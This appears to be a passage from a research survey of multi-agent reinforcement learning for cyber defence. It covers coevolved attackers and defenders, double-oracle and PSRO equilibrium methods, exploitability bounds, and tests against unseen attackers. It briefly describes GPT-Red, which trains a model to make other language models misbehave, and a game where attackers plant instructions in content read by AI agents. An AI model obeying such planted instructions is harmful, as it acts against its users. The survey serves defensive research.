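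Hemberg and colleagues ran six trials of at least 20 generations, with a population of ten on each side. In every generation, all ten red controllers played all ten blue ones. For comparison, they also evolved each side alone against a fixed opponent, which for the blue teams was an attacker with the benchmark's standard probabilities. Coevolution needed 100 pairings per generation, compared with ten for one-sided evolution.

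When one side was fixed, the learning side reached higher scores and kept them. Under coevolution, both sides had lower best scores, and their scores fluctuated. In the runs with evolved programs, the scores showed signs of oscillation, with the lead alternating between the sides. This is consistent with cycling, in which old strategies return, but doesn't prove it. Proving it would have required comparing the controllers themselves or replaying old ones against new ones.

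The coevolved defenders faced attackers that had evolved to beat them, so their lower scores don't mean that coevolution produced worse defenders. The fixed attacker was very easy to beat in these short episodes. When only the blue side evolved, even the first, randomly generated population always contained a controller with a perfect score of zero, so scores against the fixed attacker can't distinguish a good defender from an excellent one.

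Testing both groups of defenders against the same attackers would have shown which was better. The coevolved defenders could have faced the fixed attacker, and the defenders evolved against the fixed attacker could have faced the coevolved red teams. Hemberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test any evolved controllers outside the training process, and they list this as future work. They also did not train any defenders against a varied set of attack scripts.

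They also compared teams whose agents shared one controller with teams whose agents each had their own. Separate controllers worked better when the controllers were action tables, but made no notable difference when they were programs. The result for programs is consistent with PUNCH Cyber's success with an identical routine in every zone, and suggests that competition between the teams didn't by itself create a need for specialised roles.

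### Claims of zero-day resilience

Alqithami (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarially-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, claims that co-training an attacker and defenders prepares the defenders for zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws they don't yet know about. The method, HAMARL, protects a simulated factory line with eight sections, each run by an industrial controller and guarded by its own defender. A local defender can raise an alert, quarantine its section, patch it or do nothing. A global coordinator receives a summary from all eight and can isolate part of the network, patch widely or reset a machine.

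The attacker has four actions: scan, move to another section, overload the network, and tamper with data. The attacker and defenders take turns learning with PPO over 1,000 episodes. A local defender gains 1 point for a correct detection and loses 0.2 for a false alarm and 1 for a missed attack. The attacker gains more points the longer it holds sections undetected.

Alqithami reports these results, where F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected:

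| Method | Average time to detection | F1 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based detector | 87.4 | 0.42 | 17.6% |
| Team without a coordinator | 41.8 | 0.71 | 11.3% |
| HAMARL | 18.3 | 0.88 | 6.1% |

These improvements are large, but they don't isolate the effect of the learning attacker. HAMARL has a coordinator, which the team in the middle row lacks, and Alqithami doesn't specify what kind of attacker that team trained against. The most informative comparison would be with the same hierarchy trained against scripted attackers. Alqithami (2025), a longer version under the same title, claims an advantage over a hierarchy without adversarial training, but its listed baselines don't include one. It also says HAMARL only matches or does marginally better than the team without a coordinator on precision and false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier table.

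Both versions promise tests on attacks that the defenders didn't face in training, but report no separate figures for them. The closest result is a detection rate above 90% when attackers changed tactics mid-episode. Attackers could both scan and tamper throughout training, so a switch from one to the other may surprise a defender, but it only tests the defender on a new sequence of known actions. A zero-day test would have to withhold an action from training, for example by letting the attacker tamper with data only in the final evaluation.

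Alqithami also presents a theorem that PPO training in this game converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its policy slightly. The proof starts from the fact that an agent can improve while the others stay fixed, but then assumes that successive updates improve a common objective, which an attacker and a defender don't have. In the three-route game above, every update was an improvement against a fixed opponent, yet the policies still cycled. A further theorem states that the long-run share of compromised sections at equilibrium is below 100%, which would still allow an attacker to hold seven of the eight sections permanently.

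*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) uses "adversarial" in another sense. Its Blue Team and Red Team train together, but both are on the defender's side. The Red Team provides a cautious second opinion and, according to a footnote, does not represent the attacker.

The system first uses past logs to learn a causal model of which events tend to bring about others. From this model it builds a roadmap of permitted steps, which stops it from jumping from a first alert to a drastic response without collecting evidence. At each step, the Blue Team and Red Team policies both choose from the permitted actions. The Blue Team is rewarded for stopping threats quickly, and the Red Team for objecting to disruptive actions that lack evidence. If the two disagree too strongly, the system hands the decision to a person.

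The aim is to avoid needless shutdowns. Zhang and colleagues tested the design on CICIoT2023, a labelled dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices that researchers recorded in a laboratory. They also removed one component at a time:

| Version | Harmless records flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.8% | 96.1% |
| Without the Red Team | 21.2% | 96.3% |
| Without the Blue Team | 25.1% | 97.2% |
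| Without the causal model | 59.4% | 95.9% |

The full system raised clearly fewer false alarms than three existing intrusion detectors, which flagged between 8.4% and 11.2% of harmless records. Removing either policy increased false alarms more than tenfold but barely changed detection. The benefit therefore seems to come from requiring two differently trained policies to agree.

Despite the low false-alarm rate, most of the system's alarms would be false in a network where attacks are rare. The published precision, detection and false-alarm rates imply that about 85% of the test records were attacks. If one record in a thousand were an attack, the same error rates would make only about 5% of the alarms correct.

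In this test the system only classified records as attack or harmless, so it belongs with the detector ensembles described in the introduction. Zhang and colleagues do define an attacker who tampers with logs to provoke false alarms, and they prove limits on how far this can raise the false-alarm rate, but they give no results for different strengths of tampering. They consider tests with production logs and human red teams necessary to judge how the system performs in practice.

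### The missing baseline

The table compares the four studies that give details of their tests.

| Study | Learning attacker | Test attackers from outside the training run | Defender trained on varied scripts for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Yes | A random attacker only | No |
| Hemberg and colleagues | Yes | None | No, only one fixed attacker |
| Alqithami | Yes | Promised, but no separate results | No |
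| Zhang and colleagues | No | None; recorded traffic only | No |

The last column matters because co-training both gives the defender an opponent that adapts and exposes it to a greater variety of attacks than a single script would. The variety alone might be enough. In the three-route game, a researcher could write one script for each route and mix them in training. The defender would face every attack throughout training, so nothing would cause it to forget any of them. This would also take less computation, because only one side would have to learn.

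A learning attacker is worth the extra effort if it finds attacks that the script writers overlooked. Nguyen's attacker found one when it turned to SSH, but the experiment didn't show whether the defender became more robust as a result. A learning attacker can combine the simulator's actions in new ways, but like the attackers in the game models discussed earlier, it can't use actions that the designers left out.

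Research on language models shows that a more direct comparison is feasible. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains a model that writes inputs meant to make other models misbehave, and trains several defending models against it at once. It compares this self-play with training against frozen attackers, and includes tests on held-out attacks. Self-play improved the defenders' robustness on those tests, and training with several defenders instead of one made the attacks more diverse. Tricking a language model is very different from moving through a network for months, so the result may not carry over to APT defence. But it suggests that co-training can make defenders more robust to attacks from outside the training run, and cyber-defence researchers could run the same comparison in their own simulators.

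## Computing equilibria between attacker and defender policies

The double oracle algorithm avoids the cycling that can occur in self-play by keeping every policy that either side has found and training new ones against a weighted mixture of the old ones. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published the algorithm in 2003, and by 2019 researchers were combining it with neural networks for cyber defence. It also gives researchers an estimate of how much an attacker could gain by changing strategy, which a score against a fixed attacker can't provide.

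### Double oracle, step by step

Each side starts with a small pool of policies, perhaps only one. A round of the algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Work out the payoffs for every pairing of a defender policy with an attacker policy, and enter them in a table.
2. Solve the table as a small game. The solution is a Nash equilibrium that gives each policy in each pool a probability. A player uses such a *mixture* by drawing one policy at the start of an episode and following it to the end.
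3. For each side, find the best response to the other side's mixture. This search, the "oracle", covers all possible policies and not just those in the pool.
4. If either best response does better than that side's current mixture, add it to the pool and start again. Otherwise stop.

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) uses double oracle to decide which security alerts to investigate. The algorithm stops when U(π′, σ₋) ≤ U(σ, σ₋) for both players, where σ is a player's mixture of policies, σ₋ is the opponent's mixture, π′ is the player's new best response to σ₋, and U is the player's expected payoff. At that point neither player can gain by switching to any other policy, so the mixtures are an equilibrium of the whole game. The algorithm is guaranteed to get there if each player has finitely many policies and the search for best responses is exact.

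Suppose a defender has two possible policies and an attacker has three. The table gives the defender's losses, which are also the attacker's gains.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| D2 | 8 | 3 | 7 |

If the pools start with only D1 and A1, double oracle takes four rounds:

| Round | Defender's pool | Attacker's pool | Loss at equilibrium | Loss to a best-responding attacker | Policy added |
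|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 | A1 | 2 | 10 | A2 |
| 2 | D1 | A1, A2 | 10 | 10 | D2 |
| 3 | D1, D2 | A1, A2 | 5.69 | 7 | A3 |
| 4 | D1, D2 | A1, A2, A3 | 7 | 7 | None |

In round 1, D1 looks like a good defence because it loses only 2 points to the one attacker in the pool. The search then finds a second attacker, A2, against which D1 loses 10 points.

In round 3 the defender can mix D1 and D2. If it plays D1 with probability p, its expected loss is 2p + 8(1 − p) against A1 and 10p + 3(1 − p) against A2. The two losses are equal at p = 5/13, where each is 74/13, or about 5.69. The same calculation for the attacker gives A1 a probability of 7/13.

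The defender loses 7 points to A3 with either defence, so no mixture of D1 and D2 can reduce that loss, and the value of the game rises to 7. The defender can keep its old probabilities, since that mixture still loses only 5.69 to A1 and A2. To lose less than 7, it would need a new defence that does better against A3. If the search in round 3 had missed A3, the algorithm would have stopped there and reported an equilibrium loss of 5.69, even though A3 could inflict a loss of 7. An equilibrium computed this way therefore holds only for the policies found so far.

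### PSRO and exploitability

Policies in a network simulator are usually neural networks, and there are too many possible networks to search them all. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, replace the exact search in step 3 with reinforcement learning. While one side trains, the simulator draws an opponent from the other side's mixture at the start of each episode. The mixture stays fixed during training, so the learner faces a stable problem, as it would against a scripted opponent. The payoffs in step 1 are now averages over simulated episodes.

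Exploitability measures how far a policy is from safe. In a zero-sum game with value v, where L(x, a) is the expected loss of defender policy x to attacker a, it is

e(x) = maxₐ L(x, a) − v.

With only A1 and A2 in the game, D1 has an exploitability of 10 − 5.69 = 4.31. In a simulator v is unknown, and the game may not be zero-sum, so researchers usually measure how much a player could gain by abandoning its mixture. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, take the larger of the two players' gains:

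ε(p, q) = max{ maxᵢ (Dq)ᵢ − pᵀDq, maxⱼ (Ap)ⱼ − qᵀAp }

D and A are the defender's and attacker's payoff tables, and p and q are their mixtures. The first part is what the defender would gain by switching to its best single policy, and the second is the same for the attacker. At the end of round 3 in the example, the defender has nothing to gain and the attacker would gain 7 − 5.69 = 1.31 by switching to A3, so ε is 1.31. Because ε depends on both mixtures, it can be positive even when, as here, the defender's mixture needs no change.

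In a game that isn't zero-sum, such as basic FlipIt, a low ε limits how much the attacker can gain by switching policies, but not how much the defender would lose from the switch.

### Why a trained attacker gives only a lower bound

The formula for exploitability contains a maximum over all attackers. Reinforcement learning supplies one attacker, a′, which may not be the best one. Its payoff can't be higher than the maximum, so

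U(p, a′) − U(p, q) ≤ maxₐ U(p, a) − U(p, q),

where U is the attacker's expected payoff. The left side is what a researcher can measure, and the right side is the attacker's true possible gain. Apart from simulation noise, a large measured gain proves that the defence has a weakness. A small one could mean that the defence is strong or that the attacker trained badly, for example because its training run was too short.

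*AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), a poster on work by BAE Systems and others, reports that training with double oracle reduced the defender's measured exploitability on CAGE Challenge 2 from 39.52 to −12.50. True exploitability can't be negative, because an attacker can always keep its current mixture and gain zero, so the negative figure means that the new attacker, trained with PPO, did worse than the mixture it was supposed to beat. Miles treats this as the desired outcome, since the attacker found no better response. It is good evidence that the defender had become harder for PPO to exploit, but another method or a longer run might still have found a weakness. In PrimAITE, a different simulator, a genetic algorithm generated the attackers, and exploitability fell from 0.01938 to 0.0036. The two simulators use different reward scales, so the figures can't be used to compare the safety of the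 two defenders.

One remedy is to use several learning methods to find responses within the same game. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby et al., 2025) does this by extending double oracle to *multiple response oracles*. Miles is a co-author, and the poster describes the same approach. Taking the strongest of several trained attackers can only raise the lower bound. Using several methods also makes it fairer to compare defence methods, because each faces attackers trained against the others as well as against itself.

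Palmer and colleagues also try to speed up each search with *potential-based reward shaping*. The researcher chooses a function Φ(s) that scores how promising a state is, and adds a bonus to the reward at every step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For an attacker, Φ might be the fraction of machines it controls. The attacker then gets feedback as soon as it takes a machine, not only when it reaches a distant goal. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted bonuses sum to γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state). If Φ is zero at the end, only −Φ(first state) remains, which no action can change. The best policy is therefore the same with or without the bonus. Training may find that policy sooner with the bonus, but a badly chosen Φ can slow training.

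Double oracle also loses its convergence guarantee when responses are approximate. If training fails to find an improvement that exists, the loop can stop before reaching an equilibrium, as it would in the example if the search missed A3.

### An early test with ten servers

*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2019) applies the method to moving target defence, which keeps changing a system so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. An attacker and a defender compete for ten servers over 1,000 steps. The attacker probes one server at a time, and a probe takes control with probability 1 − e^(−0.05(ρ+1)), where ρ is the number of earlier probes. The first probe succeeds about 5% of the time and the eleventh about 42%. The defender can reinstall a server, which removes the attacker and erases the attacker's progress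 but takes the server offline for seven steps. The defender sees the probes, but not whether they succeeded.

The pools started with four hand-written attackers and five hand-written defenders, including one on each side that did nothing. DQN was used to train the best responses. The equilibrium payoffs settled after about four training runs per side, each taking about 1.5 hours.

A game that isn't zero-sum can have several equilibria with very different payoffs, and double oracle finds only one. Eghtesad and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment starting from pools with only the do-nothing policies. The defender's equilibrium payoff was between 88.9 and 90.2 in these runs, compared with 87.3 to 88.7 with the original pools. The starting point seems to have made little difference in this game.

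The gain over simple rules was small. Against the trained attacker, the defender's trained mixture scored 92.4 and two of the hand-written rules scored 91.3. One of those rules also beat the mixture by 1 to 5 points against each of the three hand-written attackers that took any action. These results don't show that the rule is safer, because the attacker was trained to beat the defender's mixtures rather than that rule. Measuring how exploitable the rule is would require training an attacker against it alone.

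### CyGym and Volt Typhoon

A model with ten independent servers leaves out lateral movement. In *CyGym*, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025) built a simulator with connected devices and used it to model an actual APT, Volt Typhoon. According to US agencies, this state-sponsored group has compromised critical infrastructure in the United States since at least mid-2021.

The simulation starts with about ten devices, some of them domain controllers, and lasts for 30 steps. The attacker permanently owns five machines and has already compromised 40% of the active ones at the start. It can look for new devices or exploit those it knows, and once it controls a domain controller, all its later exploits succeed. The defender can clean, upgrade or scan devices, block connections, and save or restore a checkpoint. It earns points when devices complete ordinary work, but many of its actions interrupt that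 work.

Both players can act on any set of devices at once. Ten devices have 1,024 subsets, before the player has even chosen what to do to them, so standard reinforcement learning struggles to find a good response. Lanier and Vorobeychik's algorithm, DOAR, searches them as follows:

1. For each device, use the critic to score every action on that device alone.
2. Keep the five best actions for the device, and draw one at random, favouring higher scores.
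3. Merge the choices for all devices into one joint action.

This produces a better response, though not necessarily the best. Lanier and Vorobeychik point out that it can miss an attack that benefits the attacker only when it hits two particular devices together.

The table shows how three defences performed against the attacker that DOAR computed. The fixed schedule scans every 7 days and resets everything every 30 days. In the zero-day version, the attacker also has a private exploit.

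| Defence | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff, zero-day version | Attacker's payoff, zero-day version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAR equilibrium | −14.7 | 1,328 | −32.4 | 612 |
| None | −38.4 | 1,274 | −108.4 | 954 |
| Fixed schedule | −442.2 | 840 | −1,500.1 | 780 |

The equilibrium defence was best for the defender in both versions, but in the main version the attacker earned slightly more against it than against no defence, and the fixed schedule restrained the attacker most. The equilibrium defender had learned to protect its own productivity, which the rewards favoured. Lanier and Vorobeychik found more generally that the defender acts less as work becomes more valuable, and stops defending when defence is expensive enough.

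In the zero-day version, the equilibrium defence cut the attacker's payoff by about a third. Uninterrupted work is worth only a hundredth as much in that version, which probably explains much of the difference. Whether an equilibrium defence stops an APT therefore depends heavily on how much the researchers value uninterrupted work.

The zero-day model relaxes the usual assumption that the defender knows every attack. The attacker draws a private exploit from a distribution that both players know, and the defender learns which exploit it was only after the attacker uses it. Telling the defender the exploit in advance helped most when there were few possible exploits. The model is reasonable for a new flaw in familiar software, but it does not cover attacks outside the distribution.

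These comparisons are also a weaker test than training a new attacker against the final defence, because the equilibrium policies only had to beat a few simple alternatives, and most competent policies should be able to do that.

### Networks of up to 10,000 devices

DOAR scores actions on every device, so it slows down as networks grow. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) presents MetaDOAR, which ranks the devices and then lets DOAR act on only the top few. A small neural network turns the player's observation into a vector h, another turns each device's features into a vector zᵢ, and the device's score is zᵢ · h + b, where b is a learned constant. The features include how many connections the device has and whether the attacker owns it. With the published settings, a player considers one device in a network of 10 and four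 in a network of 10,000. MetaDOAR also stores the critic's scores and reuses them in similar situations.

Ignoring a device can mean missing the best action. Lanier and Vorobeychik prove that the total loss is at most Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, if in every state the best achievable return after the best remaining action is within Δ of that after the best action overall. With their γ of 0.99, the bound is 100Δ. The proof assumes that the player always picks the best remaining action, and nobody knows Δ for a real network, so the bound helps explain the risk but can't be used to calculate the loss in practice.

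The experiments used the Volt Typhoon game with episodes of 100 steps. The table compares MetaDOAR's average payoff per device with those of DOAR and the best of the other five methods, which included IPPO, MAPPO and both versions of H-MARL.

| Devices | MetaDOAR | DOAR | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.52 ± 23.49 | 24.88 ± 24.86 | 50.01 ± 25.00 |
| 100 | 1.50 ± 0.00 | 0.996 ± 0.245 | 0.96 ± 0.21 |
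| 1,000 | 0.140 ± 0.007 | 0.070 ± 0.020 | 0.070 ± 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 ± 0.002 | 0.006 ± 0.001 | 0.007 ± 0.001 |

MetaDOAR has the highest average payoff at every network size, but these results provide little evidence about defence. The payoff is averaged over the attacker *and* the defender, so it could rise because the attacker did better. Lanier and Vorobeychik describe the game as zero-sum, in which case the average would always be zero. The error bars also come from only two training runs per method, and at 10 devices they are far larger than MetaDOAR's lead over the next-best method. The experiments show that a double-oracle loop can run on a network of 10,000 simulated devices. Showing that the resulting defence is hard to exploit would require measuring the defender's payoff separately against newly trained attackers.

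### The cost of the payoff table

Filling in the payoff table takes computation beyond that needed to train responses. Every new policy has to play every policy in the opposing pool, and each pairing needs many simulated episodes because the results vary. With n policies on each side, the table has n² entries, so doubling both pools quadruples the simulation. Solving the finished table takes only milliseconds.

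Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik reduce this cost by simulating only some entries and predicting the rest. Their method, regret-weighted payoff sampling (RWPS), rests on the observation that many entries can't affect the result. If the attacker's equilibrium mixture never uses a policy, an error in the defender's payoff against that policy doesn't change how much the defender could gain by switching. To remove prediction errors from the exploitability calculation, it is enough to simulate

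B* = n_D s_A + n_A s_D − s_D s_A

entries, where n_D and n_A are the sizes of the pools and s_D and s_A are the numbers of policies that the equilibrium uses. With 21 policies on each side and two in use, that is 80 of 441 entries. If the equilibrium uses 12 on each side, it is 360, and the saving mostly disappears.

The equilibrium isn't known in advance, so RWPS re-estimates it as data comes in. A group of small neural networks predicts the missing payoffs, and their disagreement, σᵢⱼ, measures the uncertainty of each prediction. RWPS then simulates the entry with the highest pᵢqⱼσᵢⱼ, where pᵢ and qⱼ are the probabilities of the two policies in the estimated equilibrium. It also picks some entries at random, in case the networks agree on a wrong prediction.

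Lanier and colleagues tested this inside PSRO on two artificial games small enough to solve exactly. In the first, each policy has a hidden quality that determines its payoffs. The second is Colonel Blotto, in which players divide soldiers among battlefields. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, so an exploitability of 0.024 is 2.4% of the possible range. The results are averages over 16 runs of 12 rounds each.

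| Method | Episodes simulated for the table | Exploitability, hidden-quality game | Exploitability, Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Random selection | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Every entry simulated | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

RWPS was clearly better than the other methods with the same budget. In the hidden-quality game, it matched the full table with a third of the simulation, but the full table was better in Blotto, where the equilibrium uses many policies.

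Lanier and colleagues also tested RWPS on CyGym and on a new game in which the attacker plants instructions in content that AI agents on a network will read. RWPS again found the least exploitable mixtures with the fewest simulations. However, the CyGym test used only six policies on each side and started with 25 of the 36 entries already filled in. Exploitability in that test is what a player could gain by switching to another of its six policies. Lanier and colleagues suggest that their bounds let an analyst state how exploitable a defence is without simulating the full game. Such a statement covers only the attackers in the pool, and finding a stronger attacker outside it still depends on the training step, so the lower-bound problem remains.

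### PoolFlip: training against a population

*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) uses a policy pool differently. Its game extends FlipIt with a "check" action that reveals who holds the resource. Over 100 steps, a player gains 1 point for each step in control and loses 1 point for checking and 2 for seizing the resource.

Flip-PSRO uses PPO to train a single defender against attackers drawn from a pool of five, each following a hand-written rule. One attacks at regular intervals, one attacks in bursts, one becomes more likely to attack the longer it has waited, and two check the resource before deciding. After each of 200 rounds, Flip-PSRO can give more weight to the attackers that the defender handles worst. In one version, the defender wins an episode by holding the resource more than 50% of the time, and in another the target is 70%.

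Despite its name, Flip-PSRO doesn't solve for an equilibrium. In the main experiments, the attacker pool never grows, the weights are uniform or set by a simple formula, and the result is a single policy instead of a mixture. The method is closer to training against varied scripted attackers, a comparison the co-training studies lacked.

Cadet and colleagues also tested the defenders on seven attackers that weren't in the pool:

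| How the defender trained | Average reward, five training attackers | Average reward, seven new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| On one attacker after another | 23.2 | 14.2 |
| On all five, equally weighted | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| On all five, weighted by the 50% target | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| On all five, weighted by the 70% target | 27.4 | 20.1 |

The best defender scored more than twice as high against the new attackers as the defender trained on attackers in sequence. Equal weighting alone provided 13 of the 18 points of improvement, so most of the benefit came from mixing the attackers throughout training. The defender trained in sequence showed signs of forgetting. Against the last attacker it trained on, it scored almost as high as a specialist trained only on that attacker (23.5 versus 23.7). Against the burst attacker, which it had trained on much earlier, it scored 9.2, while the specialist for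 that attacker scored 42.0.

The new attackers resembled the training attackers, following four of the same rules with different timing, such as attacking every six or eight steps instead of every four. Cadet and colleagues found that the defenders generally did best when the new interval was a multiple of four, so the defenders may have learned the timing of the training attacks. The sharp drop with the 70% target also shows that success depended on a setting whose best value was hard to predict from the training scores.

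In another experiment, Cadet and colleagues greatly reduced the penalty for checking and added earlier versions of the learning player to the pool of opponents, which was possible because both sides have the same actions. The player then did worse against the hand-written attackers. Two versions of the player reached a stalemate when they met, because both kept checking and retaking the resource. Adding learned opponents to the varied scripts did not help in this experiment, although the game may have been too simple for them to discover new attacks. Cadet and colleagues expect self-play to help more in games with more actions.

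### One defender on each side

None of these experiments tests a team of defenders:

| Study | Setting | Defenders | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eghtesad and colleagues | 10 servers | 1 | Payoffs at equilibrium and against hand-written rules |
| Miles | CAGE Challenge 2 | 1 | Gain of a newly trained attacker |
| Lanier and Vorobeychik, CyGym | About 10 devices | 1 | Payoffs against simple alternatives |
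| Lanier and Vorobeychik, MetaDOAR | 10 to 10,000 devices | 1 | Average payoff of attacker and defender |
| Lanier and colleagues | Artificial games, CyGym and a network of AI agents | 1 | Exploitability within known sets of policies |
| Cadet and colleagues | One resource | 1 | Rewards against hand-written attackers |

Double oracle could treat a team of defenders as one player whose policies are joint policies. Finding the team's best response would then mean solving a Dec-POMDP, which the cooperative methods described earlier do only approximately. If the defenders coordinated poorly during training, the loop could stop with a weak team even if a much better joint policy existed.

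The defenders would also have to draw the same joint policy from their mixture. Suppose the mixture gives equal weight to two joint policies, one in which defender A restores a machine while B waits, and one in which they swap roles. If A and B draw separately, half the time both will restore or both will wait. They could avoid this by sharing a secret random number before the episode starts, without communicating again.

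Computation is a bigger obstacle. If each pairing took three hours, the time CAGE Challenge 4 allowed for scoring an entry, simulating every pairing of 14 teams and 14 attackers would take 588 hours on one machine, not counting training. Running the simulations in parallel would be faster, and RWPS might reduce the number of pairings needed, but nobody has yet tried RWPS on teams.

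## Tests against attackers and networks not met in training

In most of the experiments so far, the defenders met the same attackers in testing as in training, or attackers from the same training run. A real intruder will probably differ from both. Researchers who test for this often describe the attacker or the network as "unseen", but they change quite different things:

| What is new to the defender | What stays the same | Example |
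|---|---|---|
| The network layout | The attacker's behaviour | A defender trained on one plant's network moves to another plant |
| The pace or order of known actions | The set of actions | An intruder steals passwords in July and waits until December to use them |
| A strategy optimised against the defender | The set of actions | An intruder rehearses against a copy of the defence |
| An action or technique | Possibly everything else | Attackers enter through a private mobile network that nobody modelled |

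To test a defender against an attacker's action that was missing from the simulator during training, researchers have to add the action afterwards. For example, the logins with valid passwords at the Polish plant would have been new to a defender trained in CAGE Challenge 4.

### New network layouts

In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) tested six learned defenders they had entered in CAGE Challenge 2, where one defender guards a network of 13 machines. The challenge has two main scripted attackers. B-Line takes the most direct route to a critical server, and Meander takes over each subnet completely before moving to the next.

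Wolk and colleagues changed the network in three ways without retraining the defenders. They swapped the names and operating systems of four user machines, which also changed the attacker's route. They did the same with two servers. They also gave the attacker extra paths from the user machines to the servers. The table shows total scores for four of the defenders across both attackers and three episode lengths.

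| Defender | Original network | User machines swapped | Servers swapped | Extra paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ensemble (second in the challenge) | −57.1 | −140.9 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| PPO trained on a sequence of settings | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| PPO with tuned settings | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| Hierarchical PPO | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

(The paper prints −166.2 for the ensemble with swapped user machines, but its six component scores add up to −140.9.)

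The best defender on the original network saw its losses roughly triple when two servers changed places. Like other defenders that read the network as a fixed list, it had learned facts about individual machines instead of general signs of an intrusion. It had also learned which decoys to place on which server, and a decoy for one operating system doesn't work on another. A simple rule that restores machines scored about −824 on all three networks, varying by only a few per cent, but the learned defenders still did far better on each one.

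Adding paths did much less harm. Wolk and colleagues consider this the most realistic of the three changes, because an organisation usually knows which machines it has but not every route between them.

KEEP's graph design, which applies the same weights to every machine, deals with much of this problem. King and colleagues shuffled the order of all the machines in CAGE Challenge 2, and the scores of their two order-independent versions changed by less than 2%. A third version also processed the graph but then joined the machines' vectors into a fixed list. Its score fell to about −1,951, roughly the same as taking random actions.

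King and colleagues also trained KEEP on a single random network of 40 machines in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator, and tested it on 50 others. On a scale where 1 means that the attacker took no machines, the version with a summary of the whole graph scored 0.996, while two earlier designs scored about 0.2 or less. But when they trained and tested the same version of KEEP on networks of 20 machines, it scored only 0.56, perhaps because the smaller training network gave it less varied experience.

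Adding or removing one machine in CAGE Challenge 2 had little effect on KEEP, but both versions performed poorly when King and colleagues added eight user machines, which nearly doubled the number of places to attack.

CAGE Challenge 4 varies the network layout in both training and testing, so a good score shows that a defender can handle new layouts from the same generator. Dudman and Bull used this variety to train one TERLA agent on all the zones, then used a copy of it for each of the five defenders. The copies scored −2,048, compared with −2,773 for five separately trained TERLA agents, −2,825 for ordinary PPO and −6,650 for no defence. Sharing experience between zones therefore seems to help. But the agent had trained on the same zones it later defended, and the attacker followed the usual script, so the experiment doesn't show how well TERLA would defend another organisation's network.

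In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) trained defenders on 30 variants of a modelled network, against three scripted attackers that searched it in different ways, then tested them on the full model, which was larger. When every alert was correct, the learned defender scored −6,501, compared with −81,009 for no defence. A hand-written rule that responded immediately to each alert did slightly better, scoring −6,147.

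Imperfect alerts were a much bigger obstacle than the larger network. Nyberg and colleagues gave each observable attack step a 1% chance of a false alert and each real attack step a 1% chance of going unnoticed, which produced about three false alerts per time step. The rule then scored −61,653, and a defender trained with the same noise scored only slightly better, at −60,355. The estimated false-alert rate was 3.3% in the emulated network on which they based the model, with simulated users at work, so the test was easier than the setting it represents.

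### Familiar actions at a different pace or in a different order

Wolk and colleagues also created RandomMeander, a less efficient version of Meander, an attacker the defenders had trained against. It behaves like Meander, except that it may attack a machine it has already taken. This wastes some turns, but it also lets RandomMeander retake machines that the defender has cleaned, which Meander doesn't do.

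Defenders that hadn't learned anything did better against the new attacker. Doing nothing, for example, scored −794 over 100 steps instead of −972. Five of the six learned defenders did worse even though the new attacker was weaker, apparently because they had relied on the original attacker's habits. The large ensemble fell from −19.5 to −26.8, and the tuned PPO defender from −22.8 to −37.5. These losses are small in absolute terms, and all the learned defenders remained much better than the rule. Only the hierarchical defender, the worst of the six in the challenge, improved.

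King and colleagues made an even simpler change by giving their "sleepy" versions of B-Line and Meander a 50% chance of doing nothing each turn. A slower attacker should be easier to stop, and KEEP's loss against the sleepy B-Line fell by about half.

The winner of CAGE Challenge 2, from Cardiff University, reacted very differently. It has a specialist policy for each attacker script and a hand-written rule that chooses between them. The rule misidentified the slowed Meander as B-Line and chose the B-Line specialist, although the defender had a policy for Meander. In the worst case, this error increased the defender's loss by 1,982%.

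This result is a reason for caution about a popular design, the hierarchy of specialist agents. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar hierarchy and credits it with a more general defence than any one specialist provides. That advantage may hold only while the attacker resembles one from training, and an intruder can easily change pace, as APTs routinely do by waiting.

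KEEP succeeded in the same test, but King and colleagues ran the slowed attackers against the version that needs a fixed layout, so they did not show that one defender can handle new layouts and new timing together. When they trained KEEP against only one of the two scripts and tested it against the other, it did about as well as the hierarchical defender of Wolk and colleagues, the weakest of their six. Reading the network as a graph helps a defender recognise the same attack on a different machine, but there is less reason to expect it to help with a different attack.

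This group also includes the held-out attackers in PoolFlip, which mostly changed the timing of familiar rules, and attackers with a new goal but the same actions. In *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2025) trained two types of attacker in Yawning Titan. The ransomware attacker earned a reward for controlling at least 80% of the network, and the APT attacker for reaching the data on one valuable machine. The defender, which also learned, detected 60% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

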